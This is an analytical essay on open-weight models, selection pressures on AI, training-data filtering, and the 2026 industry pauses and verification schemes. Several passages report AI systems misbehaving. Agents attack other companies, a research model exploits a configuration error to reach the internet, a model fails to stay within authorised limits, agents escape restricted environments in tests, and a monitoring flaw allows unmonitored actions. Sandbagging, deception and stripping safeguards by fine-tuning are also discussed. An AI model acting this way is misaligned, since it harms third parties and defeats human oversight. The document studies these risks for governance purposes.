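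Müller and colleagues raise this problem too, arguing that even if AI companies select for docility, later platforms may select for holding users' attention or evading filters, and attackers will select for the ability to attack. Boudry agrees that this could happen but considers it harm by people, as when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. He sees no reason to call the cigarettes selfish. I think that settles what to call the process, but it doesn't help anyone stop it, because a regulator can't order thousands of anonymous developers to change their products as it can a single tobacco company.

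#### Would an escaped model stay tame?

A reader of Boudry's essay offers a more hopeful comparison with feral dogs, which descend from domesticated dogs and so remain far friendlier to people than wolves are. An AI system that escaped human control would likewise start with the docility its developers trained into it.

The weakness of this comparison is that people can easily remove a model's docility. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers removed open models' safeguards with no more than several hundred fine-tuning steps. Breeders needed many generations to turn wolves into dogs, and nobody can quickly reverse that change. If people removed a model's safeguards before it escaped, it would have little inherited docility to protect anyone.

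#### What would tell the two apart?

Rana and Singh warn that the difference between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to govern without measurable thresholds. One possible measure is the growth factor, R, that a variant would have if people stopped choosing to copy it. Suppose each copy of a model leads to 1.3 copies a month, all because somebody decided to download it. Without those decisions there would be no new copies, so R is zero and this is breeding, whether one person is deciding or a million are. If R were above 1, the variant would spread without people's choices, which is what Müller and colleagues mean by an ecosystem.

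Even when people make every copy, they may not know what they are selecting. Boudry argues that a deployed language model gains nothing from deceiving people, because whether the deception succeeds doesn't affect the model's future propagation. That claim can be tested for open models. If models that hide their mistakes get better ratings, and people therefore download and modify them more often, deception does affect how many descendants a model has.

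Researchers could test a large sample of open models for such a trait and see whether it predicts how many descendants a model has, comparing models with similar benchmark scores. They could then publish the results and continue counting descendants. If developers stopped building on the deceptive models, their choices would still control which traits spread. If the trait kept spreading although most of those developers said they didn't want it, calling them breeders would explain very little. Laufer and colleagues' public dataset already records which models descend from which, but researchers would need to add behavioural tests.

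### The case for decentralisation

Spreading copies of a model across many organisations prevents a recall, but it also protects users. If 1,000 organisations hold the weights, a bankruptcy, a court order or a hostile government can take the model away from some of them but probably not from all. Nobody can quietly change all the copies either. An organisation that ran its own open model in April 2025 would not have received an update like GPT-4o's unless it chose to install it.

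Wagtail, an open-source publishing project, prefers open-weight models partly because a model's maker and its host can be different companies. Several hosts can then offer the same model and compete on price and efficiency, and unhappy customers can switch hosts.

Open weights let outsiders study a model in ways that would otherwise require the host's permission. Vo and colleagues, for example, could measure the inherited preference for owls inside their models only because they had the weights. O'Reilly's *Why open source matters for AI* argues that this access is becoming more important, because each new version of the leading closed models puts more of a product's behaviour into the weights, where nobody outside the company can see or change it.

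People who hold the weights can also repair the model themselves. If a hospital finds that its model misreads a local abbreviation, its staff can fine-tune the model that week, while a customer of a hosted model may have to wait for the provider to act. The drawback is that each user also has to notice security problems and install the fixes.

Defenders who control their own systems can act before the source of an attack is known. In July 2026, Hugging Face cut off the agents attacking it a week before OpenAI connected them to its own test. Hugging Face didn't need open weights to do that, but as attackers use AI more, defenders will need capable models too. A defender who depends on one provider may lose access during an emergency, or the provider's model may have the same weakness as the attacker's target.

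#### Are open models different enough?

Some of these benefits don't require diverse models. A thousand identical copies running in a thousand places protect well against seizure and outages, but poorly against a flaw that every copy shares.

The number of models on Hugging Face therefore overstates how much independent defence they could provide. Suppose 1,000 defenders use 1,000 different fine-tuned models, but 500 of these descend from one base model, 300 from a second and 200 from a third. The chance that two defenders picked at random rely on the same base is

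0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

If every fault in a model came from its base model, the 1,000 models would be about as diverse as 2.6 equally popular base models (1 / 0.38 ≈ 2.6).

Some faults come from fine-tuning, so the true figure would be higher, but perhaps not by much. A 2023 paper by Jain and others, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and mostly adds a thin "wrapper". Two descendants of the same model may therefore behave very differently in ordinary use but still share a weakness. Laufer and colleagues expect that if merging becomes more popular, nearly all the models on Hugging Face could become linked in a single network of descent.

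The family trees don't show how large this problem is, because they contain no data on failures. To measure it, researchers would have to try the same attacks on many related models and on unrelated ones, then compare how often the models in each group fail together. Until they do, there is a strong case that decentralisation protects against seizure and outages, but a weaker case that it protects against shared faults. A country that wanted protection against shared faults would do better to fund a few separately trained base models than thousands of variants of one.

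### How far behind are open models?

The best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, so open weights matter more than they would if the gap were years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on the index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate of its own put the average lag at three months and seven points.

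*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives another measure, based on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It takes an open model's score on its release day and finds the first closed model that scored at least as high. The open model GLM-5.2 matched the score of GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier.

The lag is longer on more specialised tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives newer figures for cyber capabilities, where GLM-5.3 is the leading open model, and for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

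| Test | Date in 2026 | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | May | 4 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | June | 3.4 months |
| Furniture assembly | September | About 7 months |
| Epoch's index of cyber capabilities | October | 6 to 7 months |

The 3.4-month figure understates the average lag because it is the lag on the day an open model comes out, and the lag then grows until the next one. If a comparable open model appeared every two months, the lag would vary between 3.4 and 5.4 months and average 4.4.

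Open models may also do better on public benchmarks than on tests their developers haven't seen. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's four-month estimate, the real lag would be nearly eight months. According to the same analysis, some companies that run open models for testers may degrade the models' performance, which would make the lag look larger than it is.

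The gap may matter less in practical work than the scores suggest. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove the rapid growth of Anthropic's revenue.

#### What a short lag does to restraint

Suppose every closed provider agrees to host a model with dangerous cyber skills under strict limits on copying and access. If open developers keep to their present pace and accept no such limits, this will only delay the spread of those skills by about six or seven months. Anyone will then be able to download a model with similar skills, and nobody will be able to recall it.

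During such a delay, defenders with early access to the hosted model could use it to find and repair weaknesses in widely used software before attackers had anything comparable. But six months won't be enough for rarely updated systems, such as industrial equipment, and it is little time to pass a law.

Slowing updates has the same problem. If one provider released a leading model only once a year, in January, while its rivals continued at their usual pace, open models would match it by about May. Its customers could then download a better open model for the remaining eight months.

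A pause by all the leading closed developers would have a less predictable effect. If open developers make progress independently and are six months behind, they would catch up after six months and be six months ahead after a year. If they depend on imitating closed models' answers and methods, they would also slow down and take longer to catch up. We can't tell from the measured lag which case is closer to the truth, because open developers could be six months behind in either one.

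### A limit that travels with the weights

Nobody can impose limits on every copy of a model after its weights are released, so a developer might try to build a limit into the weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested one such approach by removing text about dangerous biology from the data before training, so that the model would never learn it.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data in two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms on a list, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 papers on relevant topics. The program kept the roughly 92% of documents that contained fewer than two of the terms. The rest went to a small classifier, trained to distinguish worrying documents from ordinary biology, which selected the ones to keep. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The researchers also tried a stricter version without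 the classifier, which removed every document flagged in the first stage.

They then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology that didn't let them compare the possible answers, but they did about as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

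To see whether the effect would last, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, or about 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

Ordinary fine-tuning is just as important, because most people who modify a model aren't trying to break its safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia text. This quickly disabled a safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, but it did not restore any of the filtered knowledge. A safeguard that ordinary users disable by accident will disappear from many lineages within a generation or two, whereas descendants of a filtered model should usually inherit its gap in knowledge.

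#### What filtering leaves open

The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, and they did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking made it harder for them to use such passages, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search engine can find the information, a person could too, so the model may add little in that case.

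The 10,000 steps of fine-tuning that the filtered models resisted were also inexpensive. They took about 17 hours on two chips, which is about $70 at $2 per chip-hour, and a well-funded group could afford thousands of times as much. They used 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 550 billion that the models were trained on. The experiment shows that filtering is far better than the alternatives the researchers tried, but it doesn't show how much retraining would defeat it.

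The tests measured factual knowledge, mostly with multiple-choice questions, and many of the original questions were poor. Anyone who always chose the longest answer would have scored 46% on them. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could guess without reading them, but even a good score on the rest wouldn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon. Their models were small and not meant to compete with the best of their size, so larger models might work out some of the missing facts from the biology they were allowed to learn.

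Filtering training data works much better against dangers that depend on specialised knowledge than against self-replication, which depends on writing code, moving files and renting servers. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still sell a useful model, but a model that had never learned to manage a server would be of little use as a coding agent. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it does nothing about the capable models that people have already downloaded.

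## What do the limits cost those who adopt them?

Limits on copying and variation usually cost a developer more than filtering its training data does, because the limits restrict up-to-date models, custom versions and large teams of agents, which are much of what AI companies sell.

| Limit | What the developer loses | What its customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Central hosting | Customers who need to run the model themselves, and improvements made by outsiders | Custom weights, and research that requires access to them |
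| Ban on unauthorised self-replication | Some research on highly autonomous agents | Parallel agents beyond the approved number |
| Frozen weights | Research on models that learn continuously | Agents that learn from their work, if the freeze includes prompts and memory |
| Slow updates | Faster improvement, and customers who leave for a newer model | The latest abilities |

Some of these losses are smaller than they look. Suppose a programming job takes ten hours of agent work, and one agent must finish the first hour before others can share the remaining nine. Twenty agents finish it in 1.45 hours and five agents in 2.8, so losing three quarters of the agents doesn't quite double the time. A cap slows work more when all of it can be shared, as in checking 10,000 separate files, where a quarter of the agents take four times as long.

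Developers also give up fairly little by freezing only the weights, because agents can still improve through their prompts, memory and tools. A developer that froze those too would lose gains like those reported in *Self-Harness*.

### A slower schedule on Epoch's index

The loss from slow updates is the easiest to estimate. The leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 14 points a year. A developer that matches the leading score once every T years is about 14T points behind just before each update, and about 7T points behind on average.

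| Update schedule | Gap just before an update | Average gap | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two months | 2.3 points | 1.2 points | 1 month |
| Every six months | 7 points | 3.5 points | 3 months |
| Once a year | 14 points | 7 points | 6 months |

Seven points is slightly less than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The real gap would probably be larger, because the calculation assumes that a developer can catch up completely in one step each year, even without learning from customers' use of the versions in between.

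However, Epoch found that the lead on its index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median leader kept it for about seven weeks. A developer that held the lead once a year for seven weeks would be ahead for 13% of the year. Every developer spends time behind its rivals, so falling behind need not ruin a developer.

The number of customers who would leave is harder to estimate. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the last quarter's revenue at Anthropic, which develops Claude. If Anthropic released a new model only once a year, its newest model would be more than six months old for half the year. But customers often switch to a new Claude model simply because Anthropic offers one, and the figure doesn't show how many would have gone to a rival if it hadn't.

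Customers can switch models quickly. Vercel, a platform for software developers, reported that open models handled more than half of its text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending there. Developers may have moved their simpler work to cheap models and kept paying for the best model on hard tasks. A company that updated its models slowly would often not have the best one to sell.

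Anthropic would still have to pay for its computing capacity during a pause. It has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, which Yeni Şafak puts at nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that one set of agreements, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. If that capacity stood idle for six weeks, Anthropic would waste about $4.3 billion. In practice it could use the chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments, so a short pause would cost much less, but a long one would be hard to afford.

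### Does competition punish restraint?

Hendrycks expects companies and countries that hand decisions to AI to outcompete those that resist doing so. He argues that even if some developers build altruistic systems, others will build less altruistic ones that beat them. Here selection acts on developers' policies. A policy becomes more common if the companies that follow it grow faster than others or if rivals copy it.

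Suppose two developers start with equal revenue. One accepts limits and grows by 30% a quarter, while the other grows by 45%. After two years, the first has 29% of their combined revenue. A single delay does far less harm than permanently slower growth. A six-week delay would put a developer about 1.6 points behind on Epoch's index, and the gap would stay the same if the developer then continued at its old speed. The gap could widen if the delayed model would have accelerated the developer's own research.

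The reply to Hendrycks is that buyers and regulators reward docile, reliable systems too. A company whose agent deletes a customer's files loses that customer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and argues that competition can spread good practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have named a practice, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in it.

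The mechanism is real, but the evidence for it is mostly Amodei's own account. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi worries that applicants may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also points out that a safety-minded company at the front of the field pushes others to move faster as well as more safely.

Customers also reward only the kinds of safety they notice. Many liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, and in July OpenAI's agents attacked a company other than the customer they were working for. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

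A company can lose money by being careful when the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose a limit costs a developer $100 million a year and prevents $300 million of damage, of which only $50 million would have fallen on the developer and its customers. Society gains $200 million from the limit, but the developer loses $50 million. If courts made the developer pay for all the damage, the limit would save it money. Liability therefore strongly affects whether careful developers are at a competitive disadvantage. Brakel (2026) insists in *We must pressure AI companies*, a Future of Life Institute statement, that new laws must not shield AI companies from liability. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei likewise says regulation shouldn't exempt companies from civil claims.

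### The pauses of 2026

Several stoppages in 2026 provide some evidence of what companies lose by exercising restraint. The table draws on the companies' announcements, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, and accounts of Anthropic's delay in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

| Developer | What stopped | For how long | What continued or resumed |
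|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning of its latest models for deployment, and its largest planned training run of that kind | Two weeks for the first, until August 28 for the second | Both resumed, and the release of GPT-6 Astra began on September 3 |
| Anthropic, August | External tests of cyber skills, and some higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Claude Opus 5.5 came out on September 22 |
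| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Training restarted on October 1, 11 days after the incident behind the pause | Training resumed without internet access |
| OpenAI, autumn | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | OpenAI shelved the release | Its earlier models stayed in use |
| Anthropic, November onwards | The first stage of training for its next frontier model, and general release of some newer models | At least six weeks for the training, and until misuse detection improves for the releases | Smaller experiments continued, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on November 9 |

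Most of these stoppages followed security failures. OpenAI's August pause came after the Hugging Face attack, and its September pause came after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Amodei says no incident caused Anthropic's delay. The company wanted better alignment and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

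By early December, Anthropic still planned to begin the delayed training in January and said it would wait longer if its security wasn't good enough. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following. Engineers who stay on safety work after January still won't be improving the next product, so this loss to product development doesn't depend on the length of the delay.

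Halting tests also hinders safety research. Outside tests of hacking ability help a developer find out what its model can do, so Anthropic lost some of that information when it stopped them. But a pause can produce research too. OpenAI used part of its September pause to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that OpenAI repaired, and the exercise also uncovered a serious flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web's software uses.

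#### What did the pauses cost?

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say the September pause carried "a real competitive cost", but they give no figure. Anthropic warned investors that pauses can delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The warning shows that the company takes these risks seriously, but it doesn't establish that the losses have happened, because a prospectus has to list possible losses as well as actual ones.

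Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter, when its first pauses took place. It rose 45% to $16.8 billion, after growing 145% in the second quarter. Those growth rates imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. The slowdown was milder in dollars, with the quarterly gain falling from about $6.9 billion to $5.2 billion.

The pauses are a poor explanation for that difference. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi), a reading of the prospectus, suggests others, including customers' dislike of several Claude models, concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from its Fable model, the strength of OpenAI's Astra and a seasonal dip in use. Anthropic also cut its Opus prices by 20% in September. Stopping training in August would mainly affect sales of a model that would have launched months later, so most of any loss would fall after the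 quarter.

The share price doesn't show what the delay cost Anthropic either. Tech Trenches reports that the shares rose by about 7% on November 30, the morning Amodei's essay put the delay in the headlines. But index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes. In October, the prospectus had also disclosed a delay of more than a month, so investors already knew roughly what to expect.

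A company that pauses loses little ground to its rivals if they pause too. In August, leading developers appeared to slow down together, though without any formal agreement. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared this to a motor race under a yellow flag, when nobody may overtake. A company that held back alone would probably lose more than these developers did.

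Anthropic's later delay is a better test, because Google kept releasing new models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and November 18. Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. But Anthropic released models in November too. The main effect should appear in 2027, when the delayed model would otherwise have been on sale, and even then we won't know how good that model would have been.

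### Slowing down alone or together

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, the company pledged to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, even if competitors did not. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

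That condition could rarely hold for leads measured by released models. The median leader on Epoch's index stays ahead for about seven weeks, during which the leading score rises by less than two points. A company can be further ahead with a model it hasn't released, though. In an October post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

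The prospectus shows the same reluctance to act alone. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but will slow its progress only if the whole industry does. He adds that the company's business plan depends on automating AI research, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. The delay to its next model goes somewhat beyond that position, but better protection against theft also helps Anthropic commercially, since a rival with stolen weights would catch up at once.

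#### Calls for a shared limit

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter with 1,171 signatories, employees of the leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone as AI begins to automate AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the whole field if that becomes necessary, but they did not ask for a pause. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes one reading of the difference, that a pause applies the brakes while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine to the car.

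Amodei turned the idea into a plan in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

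Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei notes that parts of the second are legally difficult and need government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace on the day Amodei published the plan. A rival that endorses a slower pace gives up nothing if it can still release a new model every few weeks.

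The US government has supported safety checks more than slower AI progress. In August it was planning to vet frontier models before release. On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The United States and China have also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could help both governments in an emergency but doesn't limit what either country builds.

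In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Anthropic's releases of September 22 and November 9 were 48 days apart. If a company finished a new frontier model every 48 days, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of capability research 29% of the time. A 60-day wait would always keep it out, because a newer model would arrive before the wait ended.

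Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, so small firms wouldn't bear its costs directly. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that rules written for firms with many lawyers will still protect those firms from newcomers. He adds that Amodei has no plan for keeping the officials in charge honest. The first objection has some merit for a challenger about to reach the frontier, which would have to pay the full cost of compliance just as it began to compete with the leaders. The second applies to any regulator with the power to stop a company, and is a reason to have courts and legislatures that can overrule the regulator.

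#### Would a national slowdown hand the lead to China?

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work, but he estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

The American lead may not shrink as quickly as this suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the true gap might hardly change.

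Limits on computing power could also set developers back less than expected. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and that this alone should give them a 13-month lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so halving the American developers' computing power would shorten that lead by about three months. They would lose more over time if China kept adding chips and they didn't.

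These figures apply to a country that slows down as a whole. They don't apply to a company that slows down alone, because its closest rivals are in the same country and could continue at full speed. The figures also don't show that the available time is enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small will probably take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so requires an international agreement. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about how hard alignment is, which measuring the lead can't settle.

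### What would rivals have to verify?

Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. A shared limit would need to remove that uncertainty, because a company that suspects its rivals of cheating has a strong reason to cheat first. The information outsiders need to check compliance depends on the limit.

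| Shared limit | What outsiders would need to know | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No new large training runs | How many chips each developer has, and what they are doing | The same chips can train a model or serve customers |
| A wait before a new model helps build the next | When training ended, and which model did each piece of research | Someone has to decide what counts as safety work |
| No model above a certain capability without better safeguards | The abilities of the strongest model inside the company | A developer could hide a model, or a model could underperform on purpose |
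| A cap on running agents | The number of instances, including those that agents start | The developer may not know the number itself |

Anthropic's current delay meets none of these standards. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training begins. It still believes that the company did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That is reasonable, but rivals deciding whether to slow down too would want better evidence.

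Embedded evaluators are meant to detect violations of the limits. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators place inside some banks. They are more likely to catch violations that last longer. If weekly checks each have a 20% chance of finding a hidden training run, a 12-week run has only a 7% chance of escaping them all. Someone who broke a 14-day waiting period would face two such checks and escape both 64% of the time. Enforcing short waiting periods therefore requires continuous records of which model did what, and evaluators must be able to trust them.

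They can't yet take that trust for granted. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes when they reported in October, according to The Straits Times.

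Capability limits also need a common measure. Amodei would have a qualified agency set the thresholds, but his essay doesn't propose any. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, used alongside other tests, and OpenAI has begun publishing its own figures. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were guessing among eight equally likely ones.

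Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that a developer can calculate early in a model's life. But two companies' figures are comparable only if both test on the same text and count it in the same units. The text also has to stay secret, because a model that has trained on it will score too well. Perplexity also doesn't measure much of what makes an agent capable, since better tools and memory can greatly improve what a model does without changing how well it predicts text.

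Evaluators are much less likely to get an employee's access in another country, because neither the United States nor China would readily admit the other's inspectors to its best laboratories. Brakel therefore wants governments to invest in hardware verification, which would let outsiders check how chips are being used. This method is best suited to limits on large training runs, because such runs need many specialised chips for weeks. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. Thresholds restrict useful work less, but a foreign government would find them harder to check.
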